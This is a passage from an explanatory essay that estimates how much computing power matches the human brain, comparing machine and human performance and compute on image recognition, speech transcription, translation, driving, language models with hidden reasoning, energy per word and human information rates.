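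An independent estimate on LessWrong, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a leading network that uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, or 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ten images per second. By the post's figures, V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and an R of about 0.12. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, but the post treats it as equivalent to all of V1. If it did only 1% of V1's work, the whole-brain estimate would be 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

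The post concludes that the premise failed. CoAtNet-7 classifies still images of 512 × 512 pixels, whereas the eye has 120 million rods, the photoreceptors for dim light. The visual cortex also combines successive glances into a scene and tracks movement. The network therefore replaces less than all of V1, which would raise the estimate. But naming an object also uses areas beyond V1, and including them would lower the estimate.

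### How current networks cope with strange images

Much of the case for enlarging the network in 2020 was that people could recognise objects in distorted pictures and networks often could not. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the best networks now equal or beat the best people at this task. Older tests used blur and noise, but the web pictures used to train networks already include plenty of both. The researchers therefore invented six distortions that are rare online. In one, they rebuilt the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and in another they broke it into bent vertical lines. They showed the distorted pictures to 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each one and then chose among 16 categories, and ran 58 vision models on the same task.

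The result does not hold for every network. The models ranged from the small MobileNet to large ones trained on web data, and their accuracy varied widely. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on an existing set of distorted images, grouped by how hard people found them. The models were usually more accurate on clear pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. *DistortBench* (2026) tests a different skill, identifying how a picture has been distorted. People recognised the over-smoothing left by noise removal 83% of the time, while models that handle both images and text averaged 26%.

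Models can also match human accuracy while using different methods. Xu and colleagues found much closer agreement among people about which images were hard than between people and any model. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures drastically while keeping a network's answers correct. On a set of small colour photographs, the network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while that of a separate recognition program, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. A trial with five people showed a similar pattern, so the network was evidently using information that people do not.

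Carlsmith replies to such findings that a network can have human-level ability without making human mistakes. He is right about competence, but the findings matter more for estimating the brain fraction, because a network that relies on different cues than humans do may have no close counterpart in the cortex.

The 2025 results weaken the case for a further tenfold increase beyond BiT-L, at least for naming objects. They do not justify returning to an R of 100, because small, efficient networks may not be the ones that match people on strange images. With a brain fraction of 10^-3, a 1 PFLOP/s machine can use 10^11 FLOP per image before R drops below 1, which is about what BiT-L uses. If matching human robustness took as much compute as CoAtNet-7 uses, R would be 0.04.

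### What counts as the equivalent task

Even a network that labelled images perfectly would not match human vision. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, called naming the main object in an image a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. People also perceive spaces they can move through and objects they can use. They recognise far more than 1,000 categories, and one study found that people know about 5,000 faces on average.

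This is a reason to use a small brain fraction, and Drexler already sets aside 99% of the visual cortex for everything else. A critic would have to set aside 99.99% to bring R down to 1 with Drexler's machine figure. Storrs also thought much of the apparent richness of human vision is an illusion. For example, people do not see sharply or in colour at the edges of the visual field, though few notice.

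A more technical objection is that the brain does not separate these jobs. Higher areas send signals back to lower ones, and attention changes what the lower ones do. Carlsmith describes experiments in which a mouse's movements affected the same V1 neurons that responded to pictures, and the response to one picture depended on where in a virtual maze the mouse thought it was. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Drexler accepts that feedback and context are hard to separate from feature extraction, and includes this among the uncertainties that the estimate of the brain fraction must allow for.

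Whether it can do so depends on what the fraction measures. One definition Carlsmith considers is how many fewer neurons a region would need if it no longer had to classify objects but still had to do everything else. That number might be close to zero, since reaching for a cup requires detecting many of the same edges and textures as naming it. Drexler instead counts the neural tissue needed to do the network's job alone, which includes finding the edges and textures. This suits the comparison better, because the network has to find them too. It also gives a larger fraction, and therefore a larger R. The choice of definition could change the result more than any measurement so far has.

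Carlsmith's deepest doubt is whether the fraction exists at all. He asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and he doubts that it makes sense even to say that the answer is uncertain but must be at least a millionth. If comparing image networks with the visual cortex is like comparing wheelbarrows with legs, then Drexler's limits of 0.001 and 0.1 are no more reliable than his central guess. One can measure how much a horse and a wheelbarrow each carry in a day, or how well a person and a network each name objects, but the problem arises in going from one task to the whole animal.

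Image networks resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Their early layers contain detectors for edges at different angles, as V1 does. In one study that Carlsmith cites, features from a network trained only to classify images explained about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that drive neurons in V4, a later visual area, beyond their natural firing rates.

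Carlsmith estimates that these networks explain at least 7% of the variation in V1 activity, taking into account activity unrelated to the picture. If 7% of V1's work were equivalent to the network's, the brain fraction would be between 0.02% and 0.2%. R would then be about 20 to 200 for EfficientNet-B2 and 0.2 to 2 for BiT-L. But a network can explain variation in a neuron's activity without doing the neuron's work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording pointed out to Open Philanthropy that a trivial fact about a computer can explain half the variation in its transistors.

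## Speech, translation and driving

Drexler also compares the brain with machines at transcribing speech and translating text. The ratios he finds, 1,000 for speech and 100 for translation, are at least as high as for image recognition.

### Transcribing speech

Deep Speech 2, which the Chinese company Baidu built in 2015, turns recorded English or Mandarin into text. Drexler estimates that it needs about 1 GFLOP/s, or 10^9 FLOP/s, to keep up with one speaker. He supposes that the cortex for speech sounds and word meanings makes up more than 1% of the brain, and that a tenth of that cortex could do the network's job.

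Machine fraction = 10^9 / 10^15 = 10^-6

Brain fraction = 1% × 10% = 10^-3

R = 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 1,000

The size of the network implies a higher machine fraction. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes an English model with 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses nearly every parameter once per time step, in one multiplication and one addition. It needs about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s if it takes 33 steps per second, which assumes that it samples the sound every 10 milliseconds and merges three samples into a step. The Mandarin models, with 80 million parameters and a step every 40 milliseconds, need about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. These figures put R between 150 and 250.

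They also leave out the search for the likeliest wording, in which the program looks up short sequences of words or characters in a huge table. For Mandarin, this took over a million lookups per 40 milliseconds of speech until the team found a shortcut that made it 150 times faster. Lookups use a computer's memory more than its arithmetic units, so a FLOP count misses most of the work they involve.

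"Human-level" here meant as accurate as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team kept the better attempt. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 set) | 3.6% | 5.0% |
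| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Speech in a bus, café or street | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The machine therefore matched people on clearly read speech but did much worse than people in noise. The workers spent about 27 seconds on a five-second clip, but most people can follow speech as fast as they hear it, so real time is a reasonable speed for the comparison.

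### Speech systems in 2026

Machines have since improved greatly on the audiobooks. The gains reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply error rates of about 1.2% on the clear recordings and 2.2% on the harder ones. Spontaneous speech remains more difficult, with error rates of 5 to 12% for the best systems, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). The researchers tested one widely available system on thirteen young men with regional British accents, recorded in a quiet room, and found errors in about 10% of the transcript. Most of the substituted words changed the meaning. The system also supplied text for 57 of 69 passages that the researchers could not make out.

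People still have an advantage on some recordings. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.14% for machine transcripts compared with human ones, while two people transcribing the same clips differed by 2.57%. Systems that perform similarly on other speech can differ widely on whispers. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), two dictation systems had error rates of 7.3% and 7.4% on quiet English, but 8.8% and 34.7% on whispered English.

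These systems cost very little to run. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) timed dozens of them on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA rates at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table gives results from March 2026, with costs based on a rental price of $2 an hour for the chip, and R based on the chip's full capacity and Drexler's brain fraction of 10^-3.

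| System | Average word error rate | Hours of audio per hour of computing | Cost per hour of audio | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 | $0.0006 | 11 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | $0.004 | 1.7 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | $0.014 | 0.5 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54 | $0.04 | 0.2 |

A person often needs four to ten hours to transcribe an hour of audio, so even the slowest of these systems costs far less than paying a person to do the work. The values of R are much lower than Drexler's, partly because the newer models are larger and partly because a chip's rated capacity is more than a program actually uses. The second reason makes these values lower limits on R for each system, provided the brain fraction is right.

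### Translating sentences

Google's 2016 translation system reads a whole sentence, split into common words and fragments of rarer ones, and then writes the translation one piece at a time. Drexler estimates that translating one sentence per second takes about 100 GFLOP/s, a machine fraction of 10^-4. He thinks a person may use as much as 1% of the brain's activity for the same work, counting vocabulary, syntax and idiom but no broader understanding of the text. R is then 10^-2 / 10^-4, or 100.

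His machine figure is a little high. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) puts the system's work at 214 million multiply-adds per word piece, so a sentence of 30 pieces takes about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP if the program writes a single translation. But the program keeps several candidates and chooses the best at the end. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives 8 to 12 as the typical number. If half the arithmetic goes into writing the translation and only that half is repeated for each candidate, 12 candidates take about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. R is therefore between 120 and 800.

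One sentence per second is closer to the speed at which people read than the speed at which they write translations. At one sentence per minute, Drexler's R would be 6,000, but a translator who takes that long is also doing the thinking that Drexler leaves out.

The 2017 paper also describes a system that scored higher than Google's on a standard English-to-French test with 60% fewer multiply-adds, 85 million per piece. It stored 8.7 billion parameters, about 31 times Google's 278 million, but used only a small selection of them for each piece. R in FLOP/s therefore rose, but the machine needed far more memory.

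### How good the translations were

Wu and colleagues wrote that their translation system approached the accuracy of average bilingual people on some tests. For each language pair, bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The system averaged 5.43 from English to Spanish, compared with 5.50 for human translators, and 4.26 from Chinese to English, compared with 4.64. Human translators scored higher in all six directions tested. The sentences were fairly simple, and the raters saw each one out of context. Some raters did not fully understand what they were rating.

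In 2018, a team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues noticed that some of the Chinese test sentences were translations from another language. On text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) examined whether raters had missed differences because they saw sentences without the surrounding document. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) concluded that the parity findings came from weak evaluation methods. Professionals significantly preferred the human translations,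 while non-experts did not.

Drexler's comparison can still hold after this correction, because his brain fraction covers only work at the machine's level. But the comparison then provides little evidence about how much computation professional-quality work takes.

Machines have probably since reached that quality on some material. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) analysed an annual translation contest in which expert annotators mark the errors in human and machine versions. The human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. From English to Spanish, it came eighth out of 15. A low rank can reflect a poor human translation. In the one pair that people lost in 2023, annotators found errors in 87% of the human segments. The best systems in 2024 therefore beat the translators used in the contest, who may not have been the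 best available.

Large language models, which can do much more than translate, now match or exceed human translations on standard tests. They use roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each word piece, where active parameters are those used for that piece. For a sentence with 30 pieces in and 30 out, a model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP, and one with 100 billion needs 1.2 × 10^13. At one sentence per second and Drexler's 1% of the brain, R is 8 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. An A100 working at full capacity could run the larger model on about 26 sentences per second, for roughly 2 cents per thousand sentences. Actual costs are higher because chips rarely work at full capacity. These models also draw on much more knowledge than the 2016 system did, which would justify a larger brain fraction and raise R.

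### Tasks that machines find cheap

Drexler's comparisons all give an R between 10 and 1,000. He argues that anyone who concludes that the machine has less capacity than the brain must believe that a wide range of substantial tasks each take an implausibly small share of neural activity.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison can include only tasks that machines can already do. In 2019 these may well have been the tasks that need the least computation. Suppose that companies automate a task only when it takes less than a thousandth of a PFLOP/s. Every task on the list then has a machine fraction below 10^-3, so any task that occupies 1% of the brain must have an R above 10. A task that occupies the same 1% but has an R of 0.1 would need 10^14 FLOP/s, so it would be missing from the list, however common such tasks might be.

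Which tasks machines learn first depends on the available training data as well as on how much computation the tasks take. Baidu had 11,940 hours of transcribed English to train on, and Google had millions of translated sentences. A task without such data may remain unautomated even if it would take little computation. Early software also often uses more computation than it needs, which makes R too low for newly automated tasks. The size of the bias is therefore unknown, but two further examples show how much the choice of task can matter.

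### Multiplying ten-digit numbers

Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper. The school method requires 100 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. A computer needs only a few operations, so ten is a generous allowance. At human speed, that is ten operations in 300 seconds, or about 0.03 per second. If the person uses 1% of the brain's activity, the calculation is:

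Machine fraction = 0.03 / 10^15 = 3 × 10^-17

R = 10^-2 / (3 × 10^-17), or about 3 × 10^14

The implied capacity of the whole brain is about 3 FLOP/s. At that speed, the 10^9 FLOP that an efficient image network uses on one picture would take about ten years, yet people recognise what they see in a fraction of a second. Changing the brain fraction would not fix the estimate, because R would equal 1 only if the multiplication occupied about three millionths of a single neuron.

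As with naming dog breeds, the ratio measures how poorly suited the brain is to the task, not the brain's capacity. Translation and transcription may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because reading and writing are recent inventions. Understanding speech is much older, and seeing and moving are older still, so tasks that depend on these abilities should give better estimates.

### Driving a car

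Driving requires a person to watch the road, predict what others will do and control a vehicle in real time. Self-driving cars now do this well in some cities. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars still make mistakes that few people would. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after some cars hit gates and chains.

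NVIDIA rates its Orin computer for self-driving cars at 254 trillion operations per second, and the newer Thor at about 1,000 trillion. If one operation counts as one FLOP, the machine fractions are about 0.25 and 1. These fractions need no scaling for speed, because the computer and a human driver both work in real time.

The fraction of the brain used for driving is a guess, given in the table as a range from 1% to 30%. Visual cortex alone occupies up to a fifth of the brain, and driving also uses areas for attention and movement, so 30% is a reasonable upper limit. The fraction could be much lower, because experienced drivers can hold a conversation or plan dinner while driving.

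| Driver's brain fraction | R with Orin | R with Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

R is below 1 in every case but one. The calculation is rough, and most of its faults make R too low. It counts all the capacity installed in the car, but the software may need only part of it, and engineers often include spare capacity for safety. If a tenth of Thor's capacity were enough, R would be 0.1, 1 or 3. The calculation also counts a chip's full capacity even while the chip is idle. When Wu and colleagues ran their translator on a graphics chip, it took more than twice as long as on ordinary processors with less peak capacity, partly because the program kept moving data to and from the chip.

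NVIDIA's ratings are also for 8-bit integer operations, which are simpler than FLOP. This may matter less than it seems, since Google's translator lost no measurable quality when its main calculations switched to 8-bit integers. Combining Waymo's safety record with ratings for NVIDIA's products is a more serious problem, because it assumes that Waymo's cars carry computers of roughly similar capacity.

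The driving figures are most fairly compared with those for speech systems on the A100, because both use rated capacity. R was between 0.2 and 11 for speech and between 0.01 and 1.2 for driving. Driving is still lower, but by much less than Drexler's figure of 1,000 for speech would suggest.

### What low ratios do to an average

The highest ratios come from arithmetic and from language tasks with a short input and a narrowly defined output, such as transcribing clear speech or translating separate sentences. Ratios are lower when a system must act continuously in unfamiliar surroundings, as in driving. They are also lower when a large general model does a language task that a small specialised model could also do, but less well.

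An ordinary average of these ratios would be meaningless, since the multiplication example alone would push it into the trillions. A program with all of a person's abilities would have to do the costly tasks as well as the cheap ones. A task that occupies a fraction *b* of the brain and has a ratio R needs *b*/R of a 1 PFLOP/s machine. If the whole brain's work could be divided into such tasks, the machine's overall ratio would be:

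**Overall R = 1 / (sum of *b*/R over all tasks)**

Suppose 70% of the brain's activity goes to tasks with an R of 100 and 30% to tasks with an R of 0.1. The first group needs 0.007 of a machine and the second needs three whole machines, so the overall R is about 0.33. The ordinary average, weighted by brain activity, would be 70. Cutting the first group's computing needs tenfold would change the overall R very little, but raising the second group's R from 0.1 to 1 would increase it to 3.3. More examples of tasks with a high R therefore cannot show that a 1 PFLOP/s machine matches a whole brain while the abilities with the lowest R remain unmeasured.

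## Language models and people who write and reason

Drexler returned to his comparison in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2019 he had imagined specialised programs for specialised jobs, and he acknowledged that one general technology could do many of them. He thought this strengthened his conclusion about computing capacity, because it extended the comparison to tasks more obviously "cognitive" than naming objects or transcribing speech.

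He did not quantify the new comparison. Anyone can quantify it for an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download, if the developer also publishes how many are active.

### The computation behind a word

Language models read and write in tokens, the same kind of word pieces that translation systems use. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and processing one takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

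In many large models, most parameters sit idle at any moment. The model's layers contain blocks of parameters called experts, and a small part of the network chooses which experts to use for each token. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese company Moonshot published with its model of that name, lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 per token. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in all and 104 billion active ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 816 billion parameters and 42 billion active. For Muse Spark Open, the calculation is:

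FLOP per token = 2 × 42 × 10^9 = 8.4 × 10^10

A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, so keeping pace takes 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

Machine fraction = 2.8 × 10^11 / 10^15 = 2.8 × 10^-4

The brain fraction is again a guess. Drexler allowed 1% for translating sentences without any broader understanding of the text. A model that answers questions also draws on general knowledge and does some reasoning, so 10% is a reasonable upper estimate. With fractions from 1% to 10%, R is between 36 and 360 for Muse Spark Open and between 14 and 140 for Kimi K3.

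R falls to 1 only if talking sensibly uses less than 0.03% of the brain, or about 30 million neurons. That seems too few neurons for a task that involves vocabulary, grammar, memory and a sense of what the listener wants to know.

As with the 2017 translation system, the FLOP count does not reflect the large amount of memory needed. The machine uses only a twentieth of the model's 816 billion parameters for any one token, but it has to store all of them, which takes about 400 gigabytes at four bits each. Meta nevertheless promotes the model for use on Apple's desktop computers.

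### Long texts

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each new token to the earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the work per token grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. Kimi K3 uses ordinary attention in 24 layers and Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation that long inputs require.

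The published dimensions allow a rough estimate. Each ordinary layer has 96 attention heads, which compare tokens separately. If each head works with lists of 128 numbers, a common size, it performs two FLOP per number to compare the new token with an earlier one and two more to use the result. Each earlier token therefore adds about 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP across the 24 ordinary layers (4 × 128 × 96 × 24).

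After 10,000 tokens, attention adds 6% to the computation needed for the next token. At the model's limit of about a million tokens, attention takes six times as much computation as the parameters do, and R drops from 14–140 to 2–20. If all 93 layers used ordinary attention, R would be 0.6–6 at that length.

No person has a million tokens of text in mind while writing a sentence. Someone who has read several long books on a subject remembers some of the material and forgets the rest. A model with those books in its input has their exact wording available, but it does extra computation for every token as a result.

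### Counting the hidden reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. Kimi K3 always reasons first, at one of three levels of effort. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it wrote about 130 million tokens on a broad set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. A person talking without a break would need more than a year to say that much. A 1 PFLOP/s machine in full use could do the arithmetic to generate it in seven and a half hours.

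Kimi K3 wrote 32.9 tokens per second, about ten times the speed of speech. But if a model writes 20 hidden tokens for each visible one, its answer appears at only half the speed of speech. Cost per word is therefore misleading for such models, and it makes more sense to compare the computation behind a finished answer with the time a person takes to produce one:

**R = brain fraction × human time in seconds × 10^15 / FLOP per finished answer**

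Suppose someone takes ten minutes to think through a question and write a 300-word answer, which is about 400 tokens. A model the size of Muse Spark Open would use 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write the answer directly, and R would be between 180 and 1,800. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP, and R falls to between 3.5 and 35. Running the model this way 16 times and keeping the best answer lowers R to between 0.2 and 2.

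The higher brain fraction suits this comparison better. The person also spends most of the ten minutes thinking silently, and that thinking should be counted if the model's scratch work is.

The same formula gives the number of tokens a model can process before R falls below 1. The table assumes 42 billion active parameters and leaves out the extra computation for attention.

| Time a person needs | Tokens at a brain fraction of 1% | Tokens at a brain fraction of 10% |
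|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| 10 minutes | 71,000 | 710,000 |
| 1 hour | 430,000 | 4.3 million |
| 12 hours | 5.1 million | 51 million |

These allowances are generous for a single answer, but agents that work through many steps can exceed them. *AIM* (2026) describes an automated research agent that stores and develops its own ideas. On the Flash Attention task, the agent called a language model about 1,740 times per run and read 90 million tokens. With a model the size of Muse Spark Open, reading that much would take 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on a 1 PFLOP/s machine. At a brain fraction of 10%, R would be above 1 only if a person needed more than 21 hours to get an equally good result.

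That figure probably makes the machine look less efficient than it is, because an agent tends to send much of the same text with every call, and a computer can save its earlier work on repeated text. A simpler agent made 83 calls on the same task, read half a million tokens and scored 76.3%. The elaborate agent scored 90.5%, but it read about 180 times as much to gain those 14 points. An estimate of R for research work therefore depends heavily on how good the result has to be.

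### Energy per word

Energy use provides a check that doesn't require converting neural activity into FLOP. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical conversational speed of 200 words per minute, which gives 6 joules per word. He compares this with public measurements for 12 language models on NVIDIA data-centre chips, counting two tokens per word, and finds that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

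This calculation counts the whole brain's energy use toward the conversation, including the parts that handle vision and keep the body running. Olin-Ammentorp defends this because a person cannot switch those processes off. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy a word takes, but it does not compare like with like. If only 10% of the brain's energy goes to the conversation, the human figure is 0.6 joules.

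Hidden reasoning changes this comparison too. In the ten-minute example, the person's brain uses 12,000 joules to produce 300 words, or 40 joules per word. A model that writes 20,400 tokens for the same answer uses less energy than the brain only if it uses less than 0.6 joules per token. In conversation, at two tokens per word, the model could use up to 3 joules per token without exceeding the brain's energy use.

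Olin-Ammentorp's second estimate starts from the synapses. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each receiving an average of 0.7 signals per second, and treats each signal as one operation:

10^14 × 0.7 / 20 watts = 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second per watt

With 10^15 synapses, the result is 35 trillion. In a survey of 170 AI chips, most fell below even the lower figure, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit integers came close to or exceeded it. He expects the gap could close within the next decade.

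So chips do better per word but mostly worse per operation. This is possible if a language model needs far fewer operations per word than the brain performs in the same time. The synapse count implies 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain, whereas a model with 42 billion active parameters can generate text at the speed of speech using 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Much of that gap comes from brain activity unrelated to the conversation. It is unknown how much of the gap reflects waste, or thinking that the model does not do, and the same uncertainty applies to the brain fraction.

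Olin-Ammentorp has several reservations of his own. Treating the release of chemicals at a synapse as one multiplication is, he concedes, a drastic simplification, and joules per word are a fair measure only if language is a good stand-in for thought. The models' efficiency also depends on batching, in which a chip handles requests from many users at once. Fetching the parameters from memory uses a lot of energy, and a batch shares it. He models the energy per token as:

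**Energy per token = (*mb* + *k*) / *b***

The energy per request is *m* + *k*/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *m* is the energy each request adds and *k* is the fixed energy of loading the parameters. It is *m* + *k* for a single request and approaches *m* in a large batch, but larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. This trade-off doesn't arise in a brain, because it serves one person without delay and keeps its memories in the same synapses that do the processing.

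He estimates that those synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest memory on any chip in the survey. Brains also use little energy to learn. He estimates that a human body running at 100 watts for 25 years uses about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. This efficiency in learning matters less for how much computing a model needs to run than for whether it can learn a job while doing it.

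### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister, who studies the retina, told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them.

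People also process information slowly when they only have to memorise it, so slow fingers don't explain the low rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it unseen. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards reached 17.7 bits per second.

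Other human activities in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 for speech measured by its words. The lower figures leave out whatever makes no difference to the task. In the typing example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), pressing a different key counts as information, but small variations in how someone presses it do not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by The New York Times (2024), thought that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

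The bit rate measures how many different things a system could have done and leaves out the work of deciding among them, so a low bit rate doesn't show that the brain needs little computing power. Choosing among 32 legal moves in chess conveys at most 5 bits. Deep Blue's moves carried no more information than a beginner's would have, yet it made trillions of calculations per second to choose them. Similarly, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open produce about the same number of bits per second at the speed of speech, but Kimi K3 performs 2.5 times as many FLOP.

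The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, a hundred million times the rate at which a person acts on information. The brain does a great deal of processing to select the useful bits, and none of it appears in the person's output. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, roughly the rate at which the whole person acts on information.

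The estimate raises a puzzle that affects the brain fraction. Zheng and Meister can see why the sensory areas need billions of neurons, but not why the areas that make decisions do. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about simple decisions in monkeys. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies, yet people can follow only one line of thought at a time.

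If most of those neurons contribute little to any given thought, a thought could occupy a large part of the brain and still need little computation, which would favour a high R. Zheng and Meister doubt the usual reasons for expecting such waste. They argue that single neurons are quite precise and that there is little evidence that the brain keeps duplicates. They suggest that the neurons might instead be used to switch between thousands of small tasks, as when a driver glances from the road to a mirror to a sign. A program that only writes text may do little of this switching, in which case it would be too generous to credit it with the work of 10% of the brain.

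### What the models may lack

Crediting a language model with a share of human thinking assumes that the model already contains what such thinking requires. A sceptic can dispute this assumption, because today's models use the computation needed for what they do now, and human-level thought may need something more that nobody has yet built or estimated the computation for.

The objection is weak for a task on which the model's answer is as good as a person's, because the functional method compares only results. It is much stronger when someone scales up to a whole brain. If the abilities the model lacks require a lot of computation, they could make up most of the total, just as the tasks with the lowest R do.

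Learning from few examples is the clearest candidate. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years, or about 6 billion words. Developers train large models on trillions of words. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can store about 50 terabytes, ten thousand times what they think a person's genes and experience could fill. They note that this leaves plenty of room for inefficient storage. Some of the apparent excess might also make quick learning possible. If so, a machine that learned as people do could need much more capacity than one that only runs what it has already learned.

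Drexler excluded long-term learning from both sides of his comparison, which is fair for a short answer but less so for a job that takes weeks to master. In ordinary training, a computer performs about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with 2 when it only runs the model. By a rough calculation, if Muse Spark Open learned from every token it processed, R would fall from 36–360 to 12–120. If it had to go over each token a hundred times to learn as much as a person does from one encounter, R would be 0.12–1.2. The computing required would be manageable in the first case but might not be in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, no one has found an efficient way for a large model to update only the parameters that a new experience concerns.

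The models of 2026 have far more of what thinking requires than a strict sceptic would allow, and their success on long, skilled tasks is hard to describe as mere recall of training data. In Moonshot's July results, Kimi K3 answered 93.5% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly and scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Mozilla estimates that open models reach the same point a little over four months later.

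Models did worse on longer and less familiar work. In the same July results, the best score among six leading models was 42% on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, and 33.4% on a test of customer service for a bank. Kimi K3 got both scores, so its failures on these tests can't be explained by its being weaker than the other five models. The scores don't show whether a lack of learning or some other weakness, such as losing track of a goal, caused the failures. Newer models have also come out since then.

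Agents already make up for some of the missing learning by keeping notes and rereading them. A person who has spent a week on a project remembers most of what matters, while an agent may have to process the project's history at every step. This lets the agent complete work it might otherwise fail at, but it takes extra computation, which is one reason R can be in the hundreds for a spoken sentence and near 1 for a research project. A better way of learning could remove much of that rereading, or it could replace it with other computation.

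## What brain-level computing capacity costs

Drexler's comparisons imply a whole-brain capacity of 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s, while the driving figures imply roughly 10^15 to 10^17. Both results depend on guesses about how much of the brain a task occupies. The mechanistic method avoids this guess by counting the brain's signals and assigning a number of arithmetic operations to each.

### Counting the brain's signals

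Each electrical pulse, or spike, that arrives at a synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith starts his estimate with how often spikes arrive at synapses.

He assumes that each synapse in the brain receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, while many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100. He prefers lower rates mainly because spikes take energy. He cites a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second for each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

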